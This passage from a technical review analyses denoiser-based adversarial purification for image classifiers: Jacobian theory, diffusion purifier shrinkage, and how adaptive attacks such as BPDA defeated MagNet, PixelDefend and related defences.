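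The denoiser outputs a weighted average of the plausible clean images, and a small perturbation changes the weights. If the images don't differ along the direction of the perturbation, the average stays the same and the perturbation disappears. The more they differ along that direction, the more of the perturbation remains, whether an attacker or chance produced it.

A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the ideal denoiser can shrink or stretch a small perturbation along an eigenvector but cannot reverse it. *Provable Convergence of Plug-and-Play Priors with MMSE denoisers* (2020) states the slightly stronger result that the Jacobian is positive definite. Liao and colleagues' U-Net subtracted more than the attacker had added, on average, but they trained it on the classifier's logits rather than on squared error.

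The average eigenvalue of J is the fraction of the noise variance that remains after denoising, because the eigenvalues of Cov(x|y) add up to the denoiser's expected squared error. For example, an ideal denoiser that removes 95% of the noise variance has an average eigenvalue of 0.05. A good denoiser therefore shrinks perturbations strongly on average, but a few eigenvalues can still be large.

Manor and Michaeli found a way to compute the directions that a denoiser D shrinks least, using only forward passes through the network. They start from a random direction v, compute (D(y + cv) − D(y))/c for a small c, rescale the result to unit length, and repeat until v stops changing. For a denoiser trained on faces, these directions included the colour of a moustache, the thickness of the lips and how far the mouth was open. Perturbations along these directions survive denoising best, and a smile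 classifier has to be sensitive to some of them.

### Gaussian data

Suppose that clean images follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s along some direction. Given y, the candidates' variance in that direction is s²σ²/(s² + σ²), and dividing by σ² gives the factor by which the denoiser multiplies a perturbation:

s² / (s² + σ²)

With σ = 0.1, the factor is 0.99 for a wide direction with s = 1 and 0.0099 for a narrow one with s = 0.01. The narrow direction is off-manifold, meaning that natural images hardly vary along it. A deviation of 0.05 is common among clean images in the wide direction, so the best guess keeps nearly all of it. In the narrow direction, the same deviation would put a clean image five standard deviations from the mean, while noise of that size is common, so the best guess removes nearly all of it.

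For Gaussian data the ideal denoiser is linear, so these factors apply to perturbations of any size and at any image. Each factor s²/(s² + σ²) is always below 1, so this example does not cover the cases in which a denoiser amplifies a perturbation.

### Two data points

Amplification appears when clean data come in separate clusters. Let x be a single number, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let σ = 0.5. Weighting the two candidates gives

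D(y) = tanh(y/σ²) = tanh(4y)

At y = 1, the candidate at −1 has almost no weight and the slope of this curve is 0.005, so the denoiser removes almost all of a small perturbation. At y = 0, the two candidates have equal weight and a variance of 1, so the slope is 1/0.25 = 4. The denoiser enlarges small perturbations when y is between about −0.33 and 0.33.

The flat parts have to be offset by a steep part, because the output moves from almost −1 to almost 1 as y moves from −1 to 1, so the average slope over that interval is close to 1. Less noise makes the flat parts flatter and the steep part steeper. With σ = 0.1, the slope at the midpoint is 100, but the denoiser amplifies perturbations only within 0.03 of it. As σ approaches zero, the denoiser returns the nearest data point. *Physics Matters in PnP* notes that this limit holds for any finite set of data.

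A denoiser of this kind can protect a classifier whose decision boundary is too close to the data, but it doesn't help if the boundary is already in the right place. For example, a classifier might label an input positive only if it exceeds 0.9, when the data point is at 1. Without the denoiser, an attacker needs a shift of just over 0.1 to change the label. With σ = 0.5, the denoised value falls below 0.9 only when y is below 0.37, so the attacker needs a shift of 0.63. If the boundary is at 0 instead, the denoiser changes none of the classifier's decisions, because tanh(4y) has the same sign as y.

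The Jacobian at an input describes the denoiser's behavior only very near that input, so an attack that reaches the steep region between clusters can change the output much more than the local slope suggests. In the example, the slope at y = 0.4 is 0.60, so the denoiser shrinks very small perturbations there. But a shift of −0.8 takes the output from 0.92 to −0.92, a change more than twice the size of the shift.

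### Learned denoisers

A trained network does not satisfy these identities exactly. Its Jacobian need not be symmetric and may have negative or complex eigenvalues. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) acknowledge this in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* but still treat the Jacobian as a covariance matrix. They studied three image generators trained on ImageNet, all of which work on a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels. They added noise to 100 validation images at each of 19 noise levels and estimated the Jacobian's ten largest eigenvalues by much the same method as Manor and Michaeli.

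The generators that made better pictures had larger eigenvalues, especially in the early and middle stages of denoising. The generators' average denoising errors were too similar to distinguish the better ones from the worse. Graikos and colleagues attribute the larger eigenvalues to the better models capturing more of the variation in real images, so that a small change in the noisy input produces a more distinct output.

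A purifier chosen for the quality of its images may therefore amplify some perturbations more than a worse generator would. The evidence is only suggestive, because Graikos and colleagues ran no attacks and studied single denoising steps, whereas a purifier chains many. They also showed that training can change the eigenvalues. Training the network to denoise inputs with an extra random perturbation adds a term to its loss proportional to the average of ‖Jv‖² over random directions v, which penalises any response to small changes. Generation improved most when they suppressed responses to irrelevant directions and strengthened responses to the main ones. A purifier's designer would presumably want the suppression more than the strengthening.

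### From one step to a diffusion purifier

The noising stage of a diffusion purifier multiplies the perturbation by √ᾱₜ, which shrinks it only slightly and by the same factor in every direction. Yuezhang and Wei report this factor as about 0.90 for their CIFAR-10 settings, but that appears to be ᾱₜ itself, whose square root is about 0.95.

The denoising stage treats directions differently. Dividing the noisy image by √ᾱₜ turns it into the clean image plus noise with variance σ² = (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ, so the formula for J applies at every step. The same identity appears in the notation of diffusion models in *Spatially Adaptive Noise Injection* (2026). Let r be the factor by which the ideal denoiser at step t would multiply a perturbation in a given direction if it jumped straight to the clean image. Yuezhang and Wei's formula for a single reverse step, written in terms of r, then multiplies the perturbation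 by

(1/√αₜ) · [1 − (1 − αₜ)(1 − r) / (1 − ᾱₜ)]

In an on-manifold direction, one along which natural images vary, r is close to 1 and the factor is 1/√αₜ. Over all the steps, these factors exactly undo the shrinkage from the noising stage, so the perturbation returns to its original size. In an off-manifold direction, r is close to 0. With αₜ = 0.998 and ᾱₜ = 0.9, one step then removes about 2% of the perturbation, and later steps remove a larger share because 1 − ᾱₜ gets smaller.

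For Gaussian data and fixed noise draws, noising and denoising together multiply the perturbation by s²/(s² + σ²), the same factor as one application of the ideal denoiser at the starting noise level. At ᾱₜ = 0.9, where σ is 0.33, the purifier keeps 90% of a perturbation in a direction with s = 1, 8% with s = 0.1 and 0.09% with s = 0.01.

DDIM sampling, which adds no noise while it denoises, gives the square root of this factor when the steps are small. It would keep 95%, 29% and 3% of the perturbation in the same three directions. The Gaussian model therefore predicts that DDIM shrinks perturbations less than standard DDPM sampling, which adds a little noise after each step, and Yuezhang and Wei found that it does.

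They also simulated a simpler process in which a point repeatedly takes small steps along the score of a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian had 3,072 dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values, but only 40 were wide. The number reflects earlier estimates that natural images vary in few independent ways, about 30 for CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and 45 for ImageNet. With a step size of 0.001 and variances of 1 and 0.01, each step keeps 99.9% of a perturbation in a wide direction and 90% in a narrow one. (The paper lists 0.01 as a standard deviation, but the perturbation would then grow ninefold at each step, so 0.01 is probably the variance.)

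A random perturbation in this simulation has about 11% of its length in the wide directions. At first it shrinks by nearly 10% per step, because nearly all of it is in narrow directions. After about 20 steps, the part in the wide directions is as large as what remains in the narrow ones, and the perturbation almost stops shrinking. At the end, about a tenth of the original length remains, nearly all of it on-manifold.

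Yuezhang and Wei observed the same general pattern when they tracked random perturbations through a real diffusion purifier. The shrinkage per step began near the value they calculated for off-manifold directions and drifted towards the on-manifold value. It also departed systematically from the Gaussian prediction, and they conclude that a Gaussian is a poor local description of natural images. Another weakness is that they define on-manifold directions as those in which the score changes slowly, and perturbations in such directions survive denoising more or less by definition. They assume that real photographs also vary in these directions, which is plausible because Manor and Michaeli found directions that correspond to features such as moustaches and mouths.

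### Shrinkage and robust accuracy

If purifiers protect the classifier by shrinking perturbations, those that shrink them more should be more robust. Yuezhang and Wei tested this on CIFAR-10 with three variants of the purifier, each at five settings. Each cell shows the shrinkage ratio for random perturbations, then the robust accuracy against PGD with a budget of 8/255 and fixed randomness.

| Purifier | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
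|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full purifier (DDPM) | 0.552, 0.1% | 0.420, 1.0% | 0.299, 8.6% | 0.231, 23.7% | 0.201, 35.3% |
| Denoising only | 0.461, 0.6% | 0.355, 3.5% | 0.248, 18.5% | 0.195, 34.9% | 0.177, 43.0% |
| DDIM | 0.641, 0.1% | 0.499, 0.4% | 0.364, 2.2% | 0.281, 10.9% | 0.241, 15.6% |

For every variant, the ratio falls and accuracy rises as the number of steps grows, but almost anything else that changes with the number of steps would show a similar trend. Comparisons between variants are better evidence that the ratio tracks accuracy. The full purifier at 150 steps has a ratio of 0.201 and an accuracy of 35.3%, while the denoising-only variant at 100 steps has a ratio of 0.195 and an accuracy of 34.9%. The earlier measurements showed that FID does not track accuracy between variants in this way.

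The Gaussian model does not explain every result in the table. It predicts that leaving out the noising stage should slightly weaken the shrinkage, but the denoising-only variant shrinks perturbations most. This is likely because the variant gives the network images with much less noise than it is set to remove, and the network's Jacobian, unlike the Gaussian model's, depends on its input.

Robust accuracy follows a sigmoid curve as the shrinkage ratio falls. It stays near zero until the ratio reaches about 0.3, then climbs steeply. Yuezhang and Wei attribute this shape to the classifier. For each test image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier without a purifier. The sizes of these perturbations had a bell-shaped distribution, plus a spike at zero for images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack.

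A purifier with a ratio of 0.231 reduces a budget of 8/255 to an effective budget of about 1.85/255. The attack should then succeed on every image whose minimum perturbation is smaller than that, so the predicted robust accuracy is the share of images whose minimum is larger. Accuracy rises quickly as the effective budget shrinks through the bulk of the bell curve. At a ratio of zero, only the images in the spike are misclassified, so the predicted robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy.

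The prediction requires only random perturbations and attacks on the classifier, without attacking the purifier. Yuezhang and Wei made the prediction twice at 100 steps, first using minimum perturbations measured around the clean images and then using those around the purified clean images, where the classifier operates.

| Variant | Shrinkage ratio | Predicted, clean images | Predicted, purified images | Measured |
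|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full purifier (DDPM) | 0.231 | 27.8% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Denoising only | 0.195 | 45.3% | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.2% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predicted ranking is right and the DDIM figure is almost exact, but the prediction for denoising only is 6 points too high even with the better method. Yuezhang and Wei suggest two reasons. The first is that the curve is very steep near a ratio of 0.2, so small errors in the ratio cause large errors in predicted accuracy, and the ratio varies from image to image with a standard deviation of about 0.046. The second is that a purifier does not shrink all perturbations equally.

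Unequal shrinkage should matter a great deal, because an attacker can favour the directions that shrink least, as in the earlier example of a purifier that leaves 30 directions untouched. An error in the opposite direction may explain why the predictions come as close as they do. They assume that the shrunken perturbation still points in the classifier's most sensitive direction, but the purifier may have removed that part, leaving directions in which the classifier is harder to fool. PGD may also have missed stronger attacks, in which case the true accuracies are lower than the measured ones.

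Yuezhang and Wei lacked the computing power for a full PGD attack on ImageNet, so they offer predictions for others to test. From the minimum perturbations around purified images, they predict that the share of images still classified correctly under attack would be 42.2% for DDPM sampling, 38.0% for VPSDE (a continuous-time version of the same process) and 0.5% for DPM-20, a faster sampler with a ratio of 0.337. One of their own results casts some doubt on the 42.2% figure. An attack on a 150-step ImageNet purifier, using fixed draws and only approximate gradients, left 29.5% of images correctly classified. The two systems may differ, since their clean accuracies were 73.6% and 68.5%, but a stronger attack could only widen the gap between the prediction and the result.

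### Why similar distributions do not guarantee the right label

The best-known theoretical argument for diffusion purification concerns whole collections of images, not individual ones. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, the paper that introduced DiffPure, compare the distribution of clean images with that of attacked images as both go through the noising process. Call these distributions pₜ and qₜ. Their theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart, which is zero only when they are identical. Under the noising process it changes at the rate

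d/dt KL(pₜ‖qₜ) = −½ g(t)² · E‖∇log pₜ − ∇log qₜ‖²

where g(t)² is the rate at which the process adds noise and the average is over pₜ. The right-hand side cannot be positive, so the two distributions keep getting closer until they coincide.

*LoRID* (2024) proves a version for discrete steps with less calculus. Each noising step treats clean and attacked images alike, so considering the images before and after the step together gives the same divergence between clean and attacked as considering only the images before it. This divergence is the sum of the divergence after the step and a nonnegative term, so the step cannot increase the divergence. The theorem concerns only the added noise, so it needs no assumption about the denoiser. The continuous version does require both densities to be smooth and to fall off quickly.

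The theorem does not determine which clean image an attacked image ends up near. For example, an attack could turn every cat in a collection into a dog from the same collection, and every dog into a cat, so that each picture still occurred exactly once. The clean and attacked distributions would be identical and the KL divergence would be zero from the start, yet every label would be wrong. Such an attack would need very large perturbations, but the theorem does not assume that perturbations are small.

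For a single image, the noise hides much less than the theorem suggests. In Yuezhang and Wei's CIFAR-10 measurements, the average PGD perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 2.15 when pixel values are scaled from −1 to 1. At ᾱₜ = 0.9, the noisy versions of the clean and attacked images have centres about 6.5 noise standard deviations apart. Someone who knew both images could tell which one the noise had been added to, with an error rate below one in a thousand. The noisy image therefore still contains information about the perturbation, and the denoiser removes it only to the extent that its output does not depend on the directions that contain it.

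Adding enough noise hides the perturbation, but it also hides what the picture shows. In the example with data at +1 and −1, suppose a purifier adds noise to a clean value of +1 and then, like an ideal reverse process, draws one of the two values with the correct posterior probabilities. It returns −1 about 3% of the time with σ = 0.5 and about 22% of the time with σ = 1, even without an attack. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, raise the same objection to Nie and colleagues' theorem and illustrate it with a sample that starts from the peak at +1 and ends at −1.

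Nie and colleagues knew about this cost and proved a second theorem about the distance between the purified image and the clean one. If the network's score estimates never exceed C/2 in length, then with high probability

‖purified − clean‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(1/ᾱₜ − 1) · K + γC

Here K grows with the number of pixels and γ is half the total noise rate up to step t. The bound includes the full length of δ regardless of how much noise the purifier adds, and the other two terms grow with the noise. The bound is therefore smallest when the purifier does nothing, so it accounts for the harm done by noise but not the benefit. It is also loose, since for a CIFAR-10 image at ᾱₜ = 0.9 the middle term alone is at least 26 on the −1 to 1 scale, while Yuezhang and Wei measured a total distance of about 7.3.

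Neither theorem gives the best noise level, so Nie and colleagues looked for it by experiment. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as they added more noise, while accuracy under each of three types of attack first rose and then fell. The best setting was 7.5% of the full noising schedule against ℓ∞ perturbations, 10% against ℓ2 perturbations and 15% against attacks that slightly distort the image's shape.

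## Attack experiments on denoisers without randomness

The purifiers in this section process images without random numbers, so the same input always gives the same output. This makes them the simplest purifiers to attack. The purifier and classifier together form one larger network, and any method that finds perturbations for a classifier can run on that network.

### Computing a perturbation through the purifier

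A grey-box attacker follows the gradient of the classifier's loss at the image x. An attacker who also has the purifier D needs to know how the loss responds when x changes and the change passes through D first. By the chain rule, this is

gradient at x = J_D(x)ᵀ · (gradient of the classifier's loss at D(x))

where J_D(x) is the purifier's Jacobian at x. The attacker evaluates the classifier at the purified image, where it actually operates, and the Jacobian then scales down the directions that the purifier suppresses. If every step of the purifier is differentiable, standard software computes this product automatically, and PGD can use the result like any other gradient.

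A linear example with two input values shows how much this can matter. Suppose the classifier's score has weights (1, 10), and the purifier multiplies the first value by 0.99 and the second by 0.01, close to the ideal denoiser's factors for a wide and a narrow direction of Gaussian data. Without a purifier, the best perturbation of length 1 points along (1, 10) and shifts the score by √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05.

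With the purifier in place, the same perturbation shifts the score by only 0.20, because nearly all of its length is in the second value. But the purifier and classifier together have weights (0.99, 0.1), and a perturbation of length 1 along those weights shifts the score by 0.995. The purifier appears to weaken attacks by a factor of 50 if the attacker ignores it, but it weakens them by only a factor of 10 if the attacker accounts for it. A grey-box search would never choose the better perturbation, because on the classifier alone that perturbation shifts the score by 2.0, while the original shifts it by 10.05.

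The size of the gap depends on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget that allows each value to change by up to 1, both attackers raise both values by 1 and shift the score by 1.09. They agree because the example is simple. A real purifier suppresses directions that spread over many pixels, so accounting for the purifier changes the sign of the gradient at some pixels and therefore the perturbation.

### The first autoencoder defence, 2014

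One of the earliest tests of a purifier already showed the difference between the two attackers. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained an autoencoder to turn attacked handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset back into the originals and to leave clean digits unchanged. They used this method to protect four small classifiers. Their attack searched for small perturbations that would make the classifier wrong on at least 99% of digits. They set no fixed limit on the size of the perturbations and recorded the average distortion the attack needed.

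The table gives the error on attacked digits with the autoencoder in front of the classifier, then the distortion needed to fool the classifier alone and the two together.

| Classifier | Error, grey-box attack | Distortion, classifier alone | Distortion, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder-based | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
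| Convolutional | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

(The paper defines distortion as the mean squared change per pixel, but the values are probably its square root, since a mean squared change of 0.09 would be about as strong as the digits themselves.)

Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder cut the error under grey-box attacks from close to 100% to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when they trained it on attacks against one classifier and used it to protect another. It raised the error on clean digits by at most 0.3 percentage points. However, it made the system easier to attack when the attacker targeted the autoencoder and classifier together, which took 41% to 60% less distortion than attacking the classifier alone.

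This can happen only if the autoencoder enlarged some perturbations or moved clean digits closer to the classifier's decision boundary. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder had more blind spots because its training took no account of the classification task. With an autoencoder trained only to remove Gaussian noise, grey-box errors were between 4.9% and 11.5% at the lower of two noise levels, and the combined network was again easier to attack than the classifier alone.

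They concluded that preprocessing was the wrong place for the defence and instead trained the classifier with a penalty on how strongly each layer responds to small changes in the layer below. The distortion needed to fool it rose by 8% to 27%. This gain is small compared with the autoencoder's grey-box results, but it was measured with attacks on the defended network itself.

### MagNet, 2017

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) builds a defence from autoencoders trained only on clean images. A detector rejects any image that the autoencoder reproduces badly, on the assumption that it lies far from natural images. For CIFAR-10, two further detectors reject an image if passing it through the autoencoder changes the classifier's predictions too much. The detectors are meant to catch large perturbations, and the reformer, an autoencoder applied to the remaining images, is meant to remove small ones.

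MagNet's main results were against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. The Carlini and Wagner ℓ2 attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and MagNet raised it to 93.7%. MagNet scored at least 76.3% on each of ten CIFAR-10 attacks. However, Meng and Chen counted a rejected attack as a correct answer. MagNet scored 100% against one-step attacks with a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it classified only 86.8% of clean images correctly. These scores therefore cannot be compared with the robust accuracy of a purifier that must classify every image.

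Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet would resist an attacker who had its parameters. They proposed making the parameters unpredictable by training several autoencoders and choosing one at random. To test this, they trained eight, removed the detectors and computed perturbations through each autoencoder in turn. Accuracy was at most 0.1% when the defender used the same autoencoder as the attacker, and between 90.5% and 94.1% when the defender used a different one. Choosing at random from the eight gave about 81%, because the defender draws the attacker's autoencoder one time in eight.

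These perturbations were unusually fragile because Meng and Chen had set the attack to stop as soon as the image crossed the decision boundary, so any small difference between two autoencoders could move it back across. They chose this setting because MagNet without its detectors has no protection against stronger perturbations. But the experiment tested whether a perturbation fitted to one autoencoder happens to work on another, not whether a single perturbation exists that works on all of them.

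Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, looked for one that does. They took the part of an attacker who knows MagNet's design but not its parameters, trained 32 autoencoders of their own and minimised

‖δ‖² + c · Σⱼ (classification loss behind autoencoder j) + d · Σⱼ (excess over detector j's threshold)

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second falls as the attacker's chosen class gains a larger lead over the other classes on the output of every autoencoder, until the lead reaches a fixed margin. The third is zero once no detector would reject the image. The constants c and d balance the three terms. The attackers set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, ten times the rate they used for the defender's, to allow for differences between the two sets of detectors.

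The perturbations that worked on these 32 autoencoders also worked on the defender's 16, which the attack had never used, with success rates of 99% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. An attack succeeded if MagNet accepted the image and the classifier assigned it to a class drawn at random in advance. Attacks on the undefended classifier had an average ℓ2 distortion of 1.64 on MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-10, and MagNet raised these to 2.25 and 0.45. MagNet made attacks somewhat harder, unlike Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder, but a distortion of 0.45 is about a quarter of the maximum that the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

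Carlini and Wagner also tested APE-GAN, a similar purifier trained as a generative adversarial network on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method. This time they had the trained purifier, so they applied their attack to the purifier and classifier together. It succeeded every time, with the average distortion rising from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. The attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before purification and 5.8 after it. Carlini and Wagner infer that the attack made the purifier's reconstructions worse. They may be right, since faint lines in the attacked digits became more pronounced, but the increase in distance isn't enough to show this, because the distance after purification also includes the purifier's reconstruction error on clean images.

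Even the grey-box results depended on the choice of attack. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that an attacker who is unaware of MagNet can defeat it with a perturbation designed around the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The original Carlini and Wagner attack still failed under the same conditions. Meng and Chen had not included an ℓ1 attack among the ten they tested, and they had acknowledged that their good results might reflect a lack of sufficiently powerful attacks.

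### The feature-trained U-Net, 2018

Gu and Rigazio's explanation suggests training the purifier to account for the classifier. Liao and colleagues did this by training their U-Net to preserve the classifier's logits. Under grey-box attacks with a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, the defended classifier labelled 75.2% of images correctly.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the released version of this defence with the same budget. The U-Net is differentiable and has no randomness, so they could run PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network, without a new technique. Accuracy fell to 0%. When they chose a wrong class in advance for each image, the classifier predicted that class every time.

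The denoiser had good grey-box accuracy but failed completely here because the two attacks produce different perturbations. Liao and colleagues had trained it to cancel the effect of perturbations from a few one-step and few-step attacks on known classifiers. That training did not limit the combined network's response to other perturbations. Using the classifier in training fixed the error amplification for perturbations in the training set, but did not remove the blind spots that Gu and Rigazio had described.

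Athalye and Carlini also object that Liao and colleagues tested their defence only against attackers unaware of it. They argue that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present, and that many earlier defences already resisted attackers who did not consider this.

However, an attack computed through the purifier can be weaker than one computed on the classifier alone. This happened with Folz and colleagues' structure-to-signal autoencoder, whose gradients misdirected the attack. A fair test therefore runs both attacks and counts an image as safe only if both fail.

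### When the purifier has no usable gradient

Some purifiers include a step that cannot be differentiated, such as rounding, or a search so long that its gradient is useless in practice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced BPDA, which gets around this problem. The attacker runs the real purifier on the forward pass to compute the true loss, then replaces the difficult step on the backward pass with a differentiable function that gives similar outputs.

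The simplest stand-in for the purifier is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The attacker purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and applies that gradient to the unpurified one. The justification is that a good purifier D changes images only a little, so D(x) ≈ x. The attacker must be able to run the purifier but does not need access to its code, and the purifier does not have to be differentiable.

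But similar outputs do not guarantee similar derivatives. In the two-value example, the purifier hardly changes an input whose second value is near zero, yet its Jacobian has factors of 0.99 and 0.01. If the attacker replaces this Jacobian with the identity, the computed gradient is (1, 10), the grey-box direction, and the attack shifts the score by only 0.20, compared with 0.995 for the exact gradient. If the classifier's weights were (10, 1) instead, the same method would shift the score by 9.85, compared with 9.90 for the exact gradient. The identity works well when the purifier keeps most of the directions that strongly affect the classifier's score.

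BPDA is more effective on real networks than this worst case suggests, for two reasons. First, real classifiers are not linear, so their gradient changes as the image moves, and the attacker recomputes it at the purified image after each step. Second, the approximate gradient only needs to point roughly in a direction that increases the loss. The ideal denoiser's Jacobian has no negative eigenvalues, so a sufficiently small step along the approximate gradient never lowers the loss for that denoiser. This is not guaranteed for a trained purifier, and a BPDA attack may fail only because the approximation was poor. This problem is worse for diffusion purifiers, which chain many denoising steps.

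PixelDefend, one of two purifiers from 2018 that became standard examples, uses a PixelCNN to move each pixel, one at a time, to the most probable value within a fixed distance. Its developers thought it impractical to attack the whole process, because the gradient would have to pass through a very long chain of predictions. They reported that an ordinary classifier protected by PixelDefend had 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The BPDA attack in *Obfuscated Gradients* avoided backpropagating through the chain and reduced accuracy to 9% with the same budget.

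Defense-GAN replaces a digit with the closest image that a GAN can generate, which it finds by gradient descent. *Obfuscated Gradients* found misclassified digits among the generator's own outputs, close to the originals. A perfect search would return these digits unchanged, but the real search often ends at a different output, which makes this attack fail. An attack using BPDA succeeded on only 45% of digits. Some of Defense-GAN's resistance therefore came from its imperfect search rather than from the generator's learned model of digits.

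Athalye and Carlini used BPDA on a third defence, Pixel Deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image. The replacement step has no gradient. Accuracy on ImageNet again fell to 0% with a budget of 4/255, and 97% of attacks produced the class chosen in advance. Since Pixel Deflection is random, they counted an attack as successful only if it produced that class in at least nine out of ten runs.

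### Tests without an informed attacker

Researchers still publish new purifiers without an adaptive test. In December 2025, Song, Kim and colleagues placed a small autoencoder in front of YOLOv5, a network that locates and labels objects in a picture (*Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*). They trained the autoencoder on about 18,000 clean photographs of vehicles and tested it on 999 others.

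Their perturbation was Perlin noise, a procedural pattern that computer artists use for natural-looking textures. They set its strength in advance and did not use YOLOv5 or the autoencoder to generate the pattern. An attacker in this test knows even less than a grey-box attacker, and the pattern is not strictly an adversarial perturbation.

Mean average precision (mAP) combines how many objects the network finds with how many of its detections are right. The noise lowered mAP from 0.289 to 0.164, and the autoencoder raised it to 0.170, recovering about 5% of the loss. On a looser measure, which counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half, the score rose from 0.278 to 0.308, compared with 0.486 on clean images. On a stricter measure, it fell from 0.168 to 0.160, probably because the autoencoder blurs the edges that the network needs to place a box precisely.

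A test like this can reveal failure but cannot establish robustness. A purifier that does badly against an uninformed attacker will do at least as badly against an informed one, so the small recovery is an informative negative result. If the autoencoder had restored all the lost precision, the test would have shown only that it removes this pattern at this strength. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test gradient-based attacks or attackers who know about the autoencoder.

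Grey-box tests with real attacks can support the somewhat wider claim that a purifier helps against perturbations made for other systems or already circulating before the purifier was installed. That may be enough for some users, but Gu and Rigazio's stacked networks show that the benefit can quickly reverse once an attacker adapts.

### Perturbations aimed at the reconstruction itself

In all these experiments, the attacker tried to make the classifier give a wrong label. Other researchers have left out the classifier and looked for the perturbation that most damages the output of the denoiser or codec. This method searches directly for the directions that a purifier suppresses least, or even amplifies. These directions cannot be found by averaging over random perturbations.

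Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, adapted PGD to attack denoisers. Their method, denoising-PGD, adds a small perturbation to a photograph with Gaussian noise, then adjusts the perturbation over five steps to maximise the distance between the denoised image and the clean photograph. On the 0–255 pixel scale, the noise had a standard deviation of 25 and the perturbation could change each pixel by at most about 3.

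They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls by 10 decibels when the mean squared error grows tenfold. The table gives averages over 12 standard test photographs. Non-blind networks are trained for a known noise level, while blind networks must handle an unknown one. Hybrid networks combine a trained network with a mathematical model of the image.

| Network | Type | PSNR, Gaussian noise only | PSNR, with perturbation |
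|---|---|---|---|
| ECNDNet | Non-blind | 30.38 | 29.51 |
| DnCNN | Non-blind | 30.40 | 29.47 |
| DeamNet | Hybrid | 30.80 | 29.53 |
| DPIR | Hybrid | 30.94 | 28.80 |
| RDDCNN-B | Blind | 30.39 | 26.50 |
| DnCNN-B | Blind | 30.31 | 25.78 |

All six networks perform almost equally well on ordinary noise, so their performance on it doesn't predict how they respond to an adversarial perturbation. The perturbation raised DnCNN's squared error by about a quarter and nearly tripled the error of DnCNN-B, the blind version of the same network. Random noise of the same strength did not cause similar increases.

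DnCNN-B can amplify perturbations, as it did on the photograph known as "Cameraman". The attack lowered the PSNR of the denoised image from 30.0 to 25.1, so the typical error per pixel rose from 0.032 to 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. The denoised image must therefore have changed by at least 0.024 per pixel, about twice the attacker's maximum change to the input, 0.012. Amplification is harder to establish for the non-blind networks, because their errors grew much less.

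A likely reason for the difference is that a blind network has to estimate the noise level from the image, and an attacker can influence that estimate. DnCNN-B's outputs under attack still contained traces of noise, which is consistent with the network underestimating how much noise to remove. Ning and colleagues don't test this explanation. They describe the blind networks as having a larger region of harmful perturbations.

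Ning and colleagues also report that the networks share nearly the same harmful perturbations, but the perturbations transfer mainly in one direction. Those made for the non-blind DnCNN lowered PSNR by 0.7 to 0.9 decibels on three other networks, including the blind DnCNN-B. Those made for DnCNN-B lowered PSNR by 2.6 decibels on another blind network but barely lowered it on the non-blind and hybrid networks.

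BM3D, a classical denoiser from 2007 with no trained network, seemed to resist the attack better than the learned denoisers. It groups similar patches from across the image and filters them together. For the two photographs that Ning and colleagues report, a perturbation made for DnCNN lowered BM3D's PSNR by 0.06 and 0.22 decibels. The learned denoisers may have similar weaknesses because they all trained on pairs of clean and noisy photographs, whereas BM3D did not. The experiment shows that DnCNN's perturbations transfer poorly to BM3D, but no one aimed the attack at BM3D itself, so it may still have harmful perturbations of its own.

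These networks also received noisy photographs, whereas a purifier without a noising step receives a clean photograph plus a perturbation. When Ning and colleagues attacked clean photographs, PSNR dropped only slightly even with a budget 13 times as large, but more artefacts appeared. The large effects in the table are therefore most relevant to purifiers that add noise before denoising.

### Attacks on learned codecs

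For learned image codecs, Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, measured amplification directly. They searched for a perturbation δ that changes the decoded picture as much as possible while δ itself stays almost invisible, with a root-mean-square change of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each codec's parameters were available to the attack. Their measure is

ΔPSNR = 10 log₁₀( ‖D(x+δ) − D(x)‖² / ‖δ‖² )

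which is the shrinkage ratio expressed in decibels. A ratio of 1 gives 0 decibels, and positive values mean that the codec has enlarged the perturbation.

The table lists five codecs, each tested in two versions, one trained to minimise squared error and the other to maximise a multi-scale form of structural similarity. The ratios in brackets follow from the decibel values, which are averages over a standard set of photographs and several compression levels.

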